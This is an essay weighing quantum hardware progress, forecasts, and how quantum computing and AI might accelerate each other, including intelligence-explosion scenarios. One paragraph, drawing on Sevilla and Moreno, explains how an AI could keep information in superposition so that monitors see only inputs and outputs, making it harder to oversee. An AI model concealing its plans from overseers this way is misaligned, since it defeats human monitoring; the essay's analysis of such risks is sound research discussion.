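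Google's Willow chip passed a more important test in 2024, giving the first clear demonstration that a larger surface code could be more reliable than a smaller one. The team stored a logical qubit in grids of distance 3, 5 and 7, and each step up divided the error rate by about 2.1. At distance 7, the logical qubit used 101 physical qubits and failed about once in 700 rounds. If the same factor of 2.1 held for larger grids, reaching Gidney's target of 10^−15 would take a distance of about 81 and more than 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, ten times as many as in Gidney's design. Modest improvements in physical qubits would therefore make the machine much smaller. Willow's logical qubit also only stored information, while a computer has to run gates on logical qubits without introducing too many errors.

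Machines that use neutral atoms have gone further in this respect. Cain and colleagues report that physicists have run a full set of error-corrected operations on systems of up to 500 atoms, with error rates about half the threshold. Others have trapped more than 6,000 atoms but have not yet computed with them. In September 2026 the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, using a code that could detect an error but not correct it (Ivezic, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, 2026). Detection is useful for short calculations, because the operator can discard runs that had errors. But if each step has a 1% chance of an error, only about one run in 23,000 finishes a thousand steps without one.

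The most accurate machines use trapped ions. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits, any two of which can interact, and its two-qubit gates work 99.92% of the time, according to Aaronson (2025). In November 2026 it achieved a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, as Hughes reported in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (2026). If every operation on logical qubits were that reliable, a calculation with 100 million operations would still have about 500 failures.

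Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase have also run the Harrow–Hassidim–Lloyd algorithm for linear equations and QAOA, a variational optimisation method, on logical qubits. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that their largest QAOA run used 12 logical qubits and 97 physical ones, and that the researchers did not claim fault tolerance for the whole computation. A laptop can easily track the 4,096 amplitudes of a 12-qubit state.

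IBM and the University of Chicago used the most logical qubits, running a sampling task on 70 of them in 15 minutes. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports that encoding cut the error rate to about a tenth of the physical rate. The circuit had 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, a type for which surface-code machines need factories. A Toffoli gate takes about four T gates, so each run of Gidney's algorithm would need about six million times as many T gates as this circuit.

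These logical qubits are also much less reliable than Gidney's. Even a chip with 520 physical qubits, the size of IBM's latest Nighthawk processor, has only about seven for each of 70 logical qubits, compared with 430 or more in the factoring design. A headline count of logical qubits is not very informative without their error rate and the number of gates they can run.

### What companies and researchers expect

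IBM has published the most specific plan. In June 2026 it announced that it would invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years, and in August it still expected to deliver Starling, a fault-tolerant machine, in 2029. Starling is meant to run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. It would be far too small to break RSA encryption, because a single run of Gidney's algorithm takes 1,400 logical qubits and about 700 million Toffoli gates. It would also have only about a sixth of the logical qubits that Babbush and colleagues' attack on elliptic-curve encryption requires. IBM's plan in 2025 was to follow Starling with a machine in 2033 that could run a billion operations on 2,000 logical qubits, which would be close to the size needed to break RSA.

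Companies have reasons to announce early dates, because they need investors and customers. Independent experts are checking IBM's plan for DARPA, the US military's research agency. IBM said in October 2026 that it had entered the third stage of the agency's programme, which tests whether a company can build a fault-tolerant machine. This is encouraging, but the experts have not yet given their verdict.

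Aaronson wrote in November 2025 that it was a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the November 2028 US presidential election. People on social media treated this as a forecast that encryption would be broken by then. He explained that factoring 15 into 3 × 5 would count, and that a live possibility was a weaker claim than a probability. He thought nobody was justified in being nearly certain that quantum computers would break 2,048-bit encryption within three to five years, or that they would not break today's vulnerable encryption within five. For comparison, he recalled feeling sure in 2015 that it would take decades to build an AI that could pass a reasonable Turing test.

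Preskill expects "dramatic progress" towards scalable fault-tolerant machines by about 2030, but gives no date for a useful one. The Oratomic paper, which he co-wrote, says that substantial engineering challenges remain. Gidney recommends phasing out vulnerable encryption after 2030 as a precaution, and says he is not predicting that large enough machines will exist by then.

These views are all consistent with a small fault-tolerant machine around the end of the decade, and none implies that a machine able to break RSA is likely by then. They differ mostly on how quickly the small machine would be scaled up to one that can break RSA. Aaronson expects "smooth sailing" after the first fault-tolerant factoring of 15, but admits he doesn't know how fast progress would be.

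### How earlier forecasts turned out

De Wolf's 2014 forecast was correct. He gave a probability above two thirds to someone building an uncontroversial 500-qubit quantum computer within twenty years, and IBM built a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023. IBM's 520-qubit Nighthawk, which Ramesh described in *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor* (2026), also qualifies. No one seriously disputes that these chips are quantum computers, as people did with D-Wave's early machines. But de Wolf's forecast was about physical qubits, so we can infer little from its success about when quantum computers will be useful.

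The quantum computing researcher on LessWrong in 2013 thought AGI might arrive before any machine with more than 40 entangled qubits. Google's 53-qubit experiment ruled that out six years later. The D-Wave user who bet in 2014 that a fully entangled 512-qubit computer would take more than fifty years has not lost yet, because a chip can have 520 qubits that no one has entangled all at once. But the bet now looks bad, since IBM already plans to connect two processors in 2027.

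Sevilla and Riedel (2020) made a more systematic forecast in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* by extrapolating the qubit counts and error rates of past machines. They gave less than a 5% chance that a superconducting machine would demonstrate fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and less than 5% that any quantum computer could factor a 2,048-bit number before 2039.

The first forecast held if "computation" means more than memory, because Willow only stored its logical qubit and IBM's 70-qubit run came in late 2026. If storing a logical qubit counts, Sevilla and Riedel were slightly too pessimistic. No one can score the second forecast yet, but it looks overconfident because they extrapolated hardware trends, and the number of physical qubits needed for factoring has fallen at least twentyfold since 2020 for reasons unrelated to those trends.

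The early writers' premise that useful quantum computers were "decades away" has held up well so far, but it would be a risky forecast to make today. Seventeen years after the 2009 Singularity Summit, there is still no large fault-tolerant quantum computer. If IBM delivers Starling on time, it will arrive twenty years after the summit. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson considered it settled by August 2026 that quantum advantage is real, but still described scalable fault tolerance as "in the future" and usefulness as "a question".

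### What the first fault-tolerant machines would run

A quantum computer that could factor a 2,048-bit number would not necessarily be useful for anything else. Holzmann (2026), in *From Promise to Practice*, notes that factoring leads to no broader class of industrial applications, and that even its use in code-breaking will fade as people switch to new encryption. Aaronson lists breaking public-key encryption and simulating quantum systems as the two biggest known applications, the same two as thirty years ago.

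Simulation is the more likely first use with commercial value. Holzmann sees the best opportunities in materials and molecules whose electrons interact so strongly that the usual classical approximations fail. One example is catalysts for making ammonia, a process that consumes an estimated 1–2% of the world's energy. But much of the chemical industry relies on quick approximations or models fitted to past data, and a more exact answer is worth paying for only if it changes a decision about what to make.

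Gidney's machine would be even slower at the arithmetic in today's AI than the hypothetical quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues compared with a graphics chip. It performs about 16,000 Toffoli gates a second, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 250 of them, so the billion multiplications in a small neural network would take it about six months, compared with 26 hours on the hypothetical machine. Gidney's machine can factor a huge number in five days only because Shor's algorithm avoids nearly all the steps a classical computer would take, and no known algorithm does that for a neural network's multiplications.

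More qubits of the same kind would not be enough to load AI's data either. A QRAM for a billion numbers needs about a billion qubits. If all of them needed full error correction, even Gidney's dense storage would take 430 billion physical qubits, almost half a million times as many as the whole factoring machine.

The consultancy Gartner reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. It predicted that no company would run AI at scale on quantum hardware by 2028, and that fault-tolerant machines would have too few logical qubits for economical AI through 2030 (Davison, *AI workloads won't run at scale on quantum hardware soon*, 2026). Gartner sells advice to technology buyers, and its forecast comes with no calculation. But the forecast is cautious, since IBM itself is promising only about 200 logical qubits in 2029.

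## Which comes first, and how each technology could speed up the other

The early writers' fourth premise was that AI would come first and any gains from quantum computing would follow it. This was the weakest part of their case in 2009, but it has been correct so far. AI systems on classical chips now prove famous conjectures and choose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts do. AI with the full breadth of human abilities may still be some way off, but recursive self-improvement requires only skill at AI research, and that process is already under way. Quantum computers are not yet good enough to contribute much to it. Preskill's *Quantum error correction gets real* (2026), a talk from October, still estimates that today's machines can perform thousands of two-qubit operations, while useful ones would need to perform billions or trillions.

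The early writers were partly lucky. Quantum hardware has developed at least as fast as de Wolf predicted in 2014. AI came first because it advanced much faster than Chalmers or the typical respondent to the AGI-09 survey expected.

### Nielsen's second wave

AI might still benefit from quantum computers that arrive later. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Nielsen suggested that a first wave of conventional AIs might build a second wave of quantum ones. According to The New Atlantis, he thought the second wave might come a few hours after the first Singularity, and that the first AIs would not understand the computers they had built.

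In this scenario, quantum computing doesn't affect when self-improvement starts or how fast it goes at first, but it could provide a second acceleration later. A gap of a few hours is hard to believe. An AI might design a better quantum computer in minutes, but it would then have to wait for factories to make the qubits and their control equipment. Even on a finished machine, a single run of Gidney's factoring design takes 12 hours. A gap of months or years is more plausible, and the first AIs would keep improving on classical chips in the meantime.

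Nielsen's scenario also assumes that quantum AIs would be much more capable than classical ones. That would require a large quantum speedup for most of what an AI does, and the known algorithms for search, linear algebra and trained circuits don't provide one. Classical AIs would have to discover better quantum algorithms as well as build better quantum hardware to start a second wave, and they have begun to help with both.

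### How AI helps engineers build quantum computers

The classical program that infers errors from failed checks is called a decoder. Spiropulu and Neven describe AlphaQubit, a transformer-based decoder built by Google DeepMind and Google's quantum team. Training data were easy to produce because a program can insert errors into a simulated circuit and record which checks fail. The teams then fine-tuned the network on measurements from real hardware. AlphaQubit had a lower error rate than the best human-designed decoders.

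A better decoder makes the same qubits more reliable. On the Willow chip, each step up in code distance cuts the logical error rate by a factor of 2.1. If better decoding alone raised that factor to 2.5, Gidney's target would take about 9,500 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of more than 13,000.

Decoders also have to be fast, since a superconducting machine runs a new round of checks about every microsecond. According to Ivezic (2026), in *AI Chip Design*, IBM reported in October 2026 that AI agents had redesigned a decoder chip for $26 and cut its estimated delay 52-fold. A finished chip may not match the estimate for the design.

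AI also helps with more routine work, such as tuning each new quantum processor. This means adjusting many settings that affect one another, and Spiropulu and Neven consider AI indispensable for it. Google's team is also using measurements from its chips to teach AI how design choices affect performance, and hopes eventually to automate chip design. Spiropulu and Neven give no figures for either use, so it is hard to tell how much time AI has saved. Chen and colleagues call the relationship between the two fields "asymmetric" because AI is becoming an essential tool for building and running quantum devices, while researchers are still exploring what quantum computing can do for AI.

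The most measurable gains are in circuit design. In Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), researchers gave Claude plain-language specifications for eight circuits from chemistry, optimisation, physics simulation and number theory, and an automatic evaluator checked and scored each design. Working largely on its own, Claude improved on the best published circuits, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic concludes that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner than expected.

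That is likely, but a faster circuit shortens the calculation much more than it shrinks the machine. A run that takes a tenth as long can tolerate logical qubits that fail ten times as often. Under Gidney's assumptions about noise, this lets engineers reduce the code distance by 2. A reduction from 25 to 23, for example, cuts the number of physical qubits in each logical qubit by only about 15%. To make the machine much smaller, the new circuit would also have to use fewer logical qubits.

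### AI as a quantum theorist

In September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 supplied a key step in a proof by Aaronson and Freek Witteveen of CWI. Their result concerns QMA, a class of problems in which a quantum computer checks a proof that is itself a quantum state. The checker sometimes rejects a valid proof. Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery had already shown how to make the chance of this doubly exponentially small, roughly 1 in 2^(2^n). Aaronson and Witteveen proved that no method can do better if it treats the checking procedure as a black box.

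The Quantum Insider's *GPT-5 Serves as Research Assistant* (2025) reports that the model's first attempts were wrong. After Aaronson corrected it a few times, it suggested a simple function that measures how close the checker comes to certainty. Known theorems about approximation then gave the limit. Aaronson thought at the time that GPT-5 almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper correctly, but could help an expert who was stuck.

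Fourteen months later, an AI system proved a much more important result, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture implies that exponential savings in queries on yes-or-no problems require special inputs. Turturean's company, Physical Superintelligence, ran its research system on the problem using a non-public Anthropic model, and the system had a full proof during the third day. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. He also notes that most experts already doubted that the speedups the theorem rules out existed.

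Both proofs set limits on quantum computers, but later that month Claude found something new that quantum computers can do. A lattice is a regular pattern of points in a space with many dimensions. Some problems about lattices seem so hard that cryptographers have built new encryption standards on them. The standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which keeps the encryption keys short. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking why the designers didn't accept longer keys and use less structure, which would make a clever attack less likely.

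Claude's algorithm solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows roughly as n^(log n), where n measures the size of the structure. This is far slower than exponential growth. If the algorithm took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, a problem with n = 1,024 would take about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^308 for an algorithm that takes 2^n. But at a million steps per second, 10^30 steps would still take about 3 × 10^16 years.

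The computation required also grows exponentially with a power of the lattice's rank, roughly the number of structured blocks it contains. Aaronson thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve this scaling, according to an update that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. Anthropic says the result poses no practical threat but has lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major encryption standards. Otto (2026) likewise reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the result weakens the mathematics behind them only slightly.

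The lattice algorithm won't speed up AI, because training a neural network is not a lattice problem of this kind. But it weakens one reason to believe the early writers' second premise. New quantum methods had depended on rare, unpredictable human insights. If AI can now search for these methods, a long run of human failures is weaker evidence that no useful quantum algorithm for machine learning exists.

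Nielsen also suggested in 2009 that a quantum AI might understand quantum computers because it was made from them. These results count against that suggestion, because GPT-5 and Claude contributed to quantum theory while running on classical chips.

AI is also improving classical algorithms, which makes it harder for quantum ones to compete. In October and November 2026, OpenAI settled how the number of steps needed to multiply two N by N matrices grows with N (Aaronson, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). The best possible classical method takes about N^2.25 steps, and the quantum method takes about N². For matrices 16,000 entries wide, the largest possible quantum speedup therefore falls from a factor of 16,000 to about 11, ignoring constant factors. Matrix methods with exponents this low usually have enormous constant factors, so AI developers may never run this one. But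 anyone who expects AI to find better quantum algorithms should also expect it to find better classical ones.

### Computing power or new ideas

Even many new quantum algorithms might not change how people think about AI. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) argued that quantum computing adds computing power to methods researchers already understand. They wrote for AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, but they applied the same reasoning to making AI more capable.

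Sevilla and Moreno observed that researchers usually start by defining a problem precisely, then solve it in theory, find an inefficient method, and finally make the method practical. They knew of no case in which quantum computing had produced the insight needed to define a problem. It had only given faster solutions to problems already defined. AI researchers could therefore treat a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator" and reason about a slower classical machine that did the same job. Quantum computing might lead to a compute overhang, in which extra computing power suddenly makes known but inefficient algorithms practical, but it would not lead to a similar surplus of insight.

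Claude's lattice algorithm fits this argument, since cryptographers had defined the problem long before. Tang's work on recommendation systems fits less well, because Tang found a fast classical algorithm by studying a quantum one, so quantum computing can lead to new algorithms. Sevilla and Moreno allow for rare cases like this. Their argument is better supported as a claim about defining problems than about inventing algorithms.

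A quantum computer speeds up only some computations, so "accelerator" is also too generous a word for it. Sevilla and Moreno worried that developers with quantum computers might find AI designs by brute-force search, and that these would be harder to understand. But even with Grover's algorithm, a brute-force search through a large network's possible settings would take far too long. For most of what AI does, a quantum computer would not provide the extra computing power needed for a compute overhang.

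Sevilla and Moreno did find one way quantum hardware would matter apart from its speed. Reading a quantum computer's state mid-computation disturbs it, so people monitoring an AI could inspect only the inputs and outputs of its quantum steps. An AI on classical chips that encrypted its plans for no clear reason would look suspicious, but one that kept the same information in superposition might just be using a quantum speedup. A second wave of quantum AIs could therefore be harder to oversee than the first, even if it were no more capable.

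### Better data, chips and energy through simulation

Sevilla and Moreno left open whether quantum computers might improve classical ones by helping scientists discover new materials. This is the most plausible way for quantum computing to speed up recursive self-improvement, because simulating molecules and materials is among its best-supported uses. But the benefit would reach AI only after several other steps, starting with building a useful quantum computer. Under IBM's 2025 plan, no machine would approach even the low end of Preskill's range for useful quantum computers before 2033.

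After that, producing training data would take the fewest steps. Spiropulu and Neven compare a quantum computer to a programmable laboratory for experiments that are otherwise difficult or impossible. Many chemistry models learn from calculations of how electrons behave, so they can be only as accurate as those calculations. A quantum computer could supply more accurate training data for strongly interacting electrons.

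Quantum computers might also help determine the shapes of proteins. The main database of protein structures took fifty years to assemble, and common laboratory methods often fail when a protein is attached to a membrane or another molecule. Google and the University of California, Berkeley, have shown that the behaviour of nuclear spins, combined with a quantum computation, can reveal details of the shapes of small organic molecules. Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend this method to proteins.

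Once such data existed, researchers could train a chemistry model within months. The model would be valuable to drug and materials companies, but it would do little directly for an AI that improves other AI systems, because that AI learns mostly from other kinds of data.

Better chips would help AI research more directly, but they would take longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, give estimates for several of the delays:

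1. **Find the material.** Scientists simulate candidates on a quantum computer, then make the best ones and test them. Davidson and colleagues say that basic materials science sometimes takes a very long time to affect chips.
2. **Adapt the factories.** Fitting new technology into existing chip factories takes months. If the material needs a new factory, building one takes years.
3. **Make enough chips.** Matching the existing stock of AI chips would take about another year, judging by how quickly Nvidia's sales have grown.
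4. **Train an AI on them.** A leading model takes about three months to train.

Even if the first step took no time, it would therefore take well over a year for a new material to lead to a better AI. Davidson and colleagues also think materials science contributes less to chip progress than chip design or research on the machines that print chips.

Help with energy would probably take longest. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that training a large language model takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, as much as a nuclear power station produces in ten hours. They suggest that quantum simulation could help engineers design fusion reactors by showing how fuel behaves just before it ignites. Experiments under those conditions last less than a billionth of a second, and collecting a full second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. Even with better data, engineers would have to design a reactor,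 build it and connect it to the grid.

AI could shorten some of these delays by planning the experiments or running the factories. It could also reduce the need for the quantum simulation if models trained on ordinary data learned to predict materials well enough.

### A limit on the overall speedup

Simple arithmetic limits how much any of this could speed up AI research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a quantum computer makes 5 days of that work instantaneous. The other 95 days remain, so the project finishes 100/95, or about 1.05, times as fast. If f is the share of the work that becomes instantaneous, the overall speedup is

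1 / (1 − f)

If that share becomes s times faster instead, the speedup is

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of the work | Overall speedup if that share is instantaneous | Overall speedup if it is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.82 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.26 |

An exponential quantum speedup on a twentieth of the work therefore shortens the total time hardly more than a tenfold speedup would. The share of the work that quantum computers can speed up matters much more, and for AI research it appears to be small today. Researchers and their AI systems spend their time writing code, running experiments on classical chips and interpreting the results. None of these tasks depends on factoring or on simulating quantum systems.

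Simulation's share of the work could grow as AI speeds up everything else. Suppose designing a better computer takes 100 days, 5 of them spent on simulation, and AI makes the other work ten times faster. The other 95 days shrink to 9.5, so simulation is now about a third of the total. Making it instantaneous would then speed up the project about 1.5 times. This makes a weaker version of Nielsen's scenario plausible. The more the first wave of AIs accelerates other research, the more they might gain from a quantum computer, if simulation is still the bottleneck.

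The formula covers only time saved on work that people or AIs would have done anyway, so it leaves out discoveries that no one could have made without a quantum computer. If a simulation led to a chip that doubled the compute available for research, Ord's model would apply instead. With λ at one half, doubling the compute makes AI improve about 1.4 times as fast at every level of efficiency. That would be a substantial gain, but a chip developed without a quantum computer would have the same effect if it also doubled the compute.

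### Would an intelligence explosion wait for quantum hardware?

Davidson and colleagues divide recursive self-improvement into three feedback loops: AI improves software, including training methods and data; AI designs better chips; and AI and robots build more chip factories and produce more chips. The paper doesn't discuss quantum computers, but they would belong mainly to the two hardware loops because they must be designed and manufactured.

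The table gives Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates. It measures room to improve in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. The odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to improve | Where quantum computing could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold | New quantum algorithms, once machines can run them |
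| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About a millionfold | Quantum processors, and materials for classical chips |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold | Mass production of quantum computers |

A software intelligence explosion would run on existing chips, so it would not need quantum hardware. Each round of improvement would take months or less. If the explosion lasted a year, even a quantum computer already under construction might be finished too late to affect it. The early writers' decision to set quantum computing aside is easiest to defend if the explosion takes this form.

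Quantum computing is more likely to matter if software improvements run out. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further progress depends on better hardware. In another, the software loop never accelerates by itself, and progress at first continues at about the pace of 2020–2024. Either would leave years in which AI could help engineers finish a fault-tolerant quantum computer and use it to look for better materials. Even then, quantum computers would compete for money and factories with improved classical chips, which speed up nearly everything an AI does.

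Davidson and colleagues' third scenario is closest to Nielsen's. A large software explosion produces AIs so good at engineering that new hardware takes much less time to develop. Quantum computers could then follow fairly soon, but the intelligence explosion would already have happened.

### Whether advanced AI will use quantum computers

Spiropulu and Neven think advanced AI will eventually use quantum computers, whichever technology comes first. Information always has a physical form, so the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can perform. Quantum physics allows every classical operation and others as well. They expect the most advanced AI to use the richest set of operations available, and predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old. Their timeline of AI begins in 1950, so this would be in 2050.

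They also think quantum computers could reduce the computation needed for training. If a developer passes n training examples t times through a network with about n weights, training takes roughly t · n² steps on classical chips. They suggest that a quantum computer with QRAM could load the data once and reuse them, for a total of about n + t · log n steps. For a trillion examples and a hundred passes, that would reduce the total from roughly 10^26 steps to about 10^12. But they acknowledge that no one knows how to build a fault-tolerant QRAM that is fast and affordable enough. The quantum training method they have in mind also doesn't give developers the network's weights.

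The argument from physics shows that an AI with both quantum and classical computers could do more than an AI with only classical chips, but not how much of the AI's work would move to quantum hardware. For example, the AI would still multiply two matrices on a classical chip if that was cheaper.

Orzel thinks the two technologies have basically nothing to do with each other and advises people to stop listening to anyone who says that quantum computing is the key to AI. He points out that a quantum computer could run an ordinary program, but so could a bag of pennies with rules for flipping them, and it would be about as useful. Even in the best case, he expects quantum computers to be specialised tools for a few types of problem.

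Current knowledge of quantum algorithms supports Orzel's view of how AI runs. His broader claim that the technologies are unrelated was doubtful even when he wrote it in 2025, because AlphaQubit existed by then. Claude's circuits and lattice algorithm have since made it harder to defend. He was answering people who hoped quantum computing would help AI, but so far AI has mostly helped quantum computing.

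Spiropulu and Neven's prediction is also less radical than it sounds, because a language model running on classical chips would count as Quantum AI if it sent one chemistry problem to a quantum computer. Sevilla and Moreno asked in 2019 whether a future AI would be quantum throughout or a classical system that calls on quantum subroutines. The known algorithms favour a classical system with quantum subroutines.
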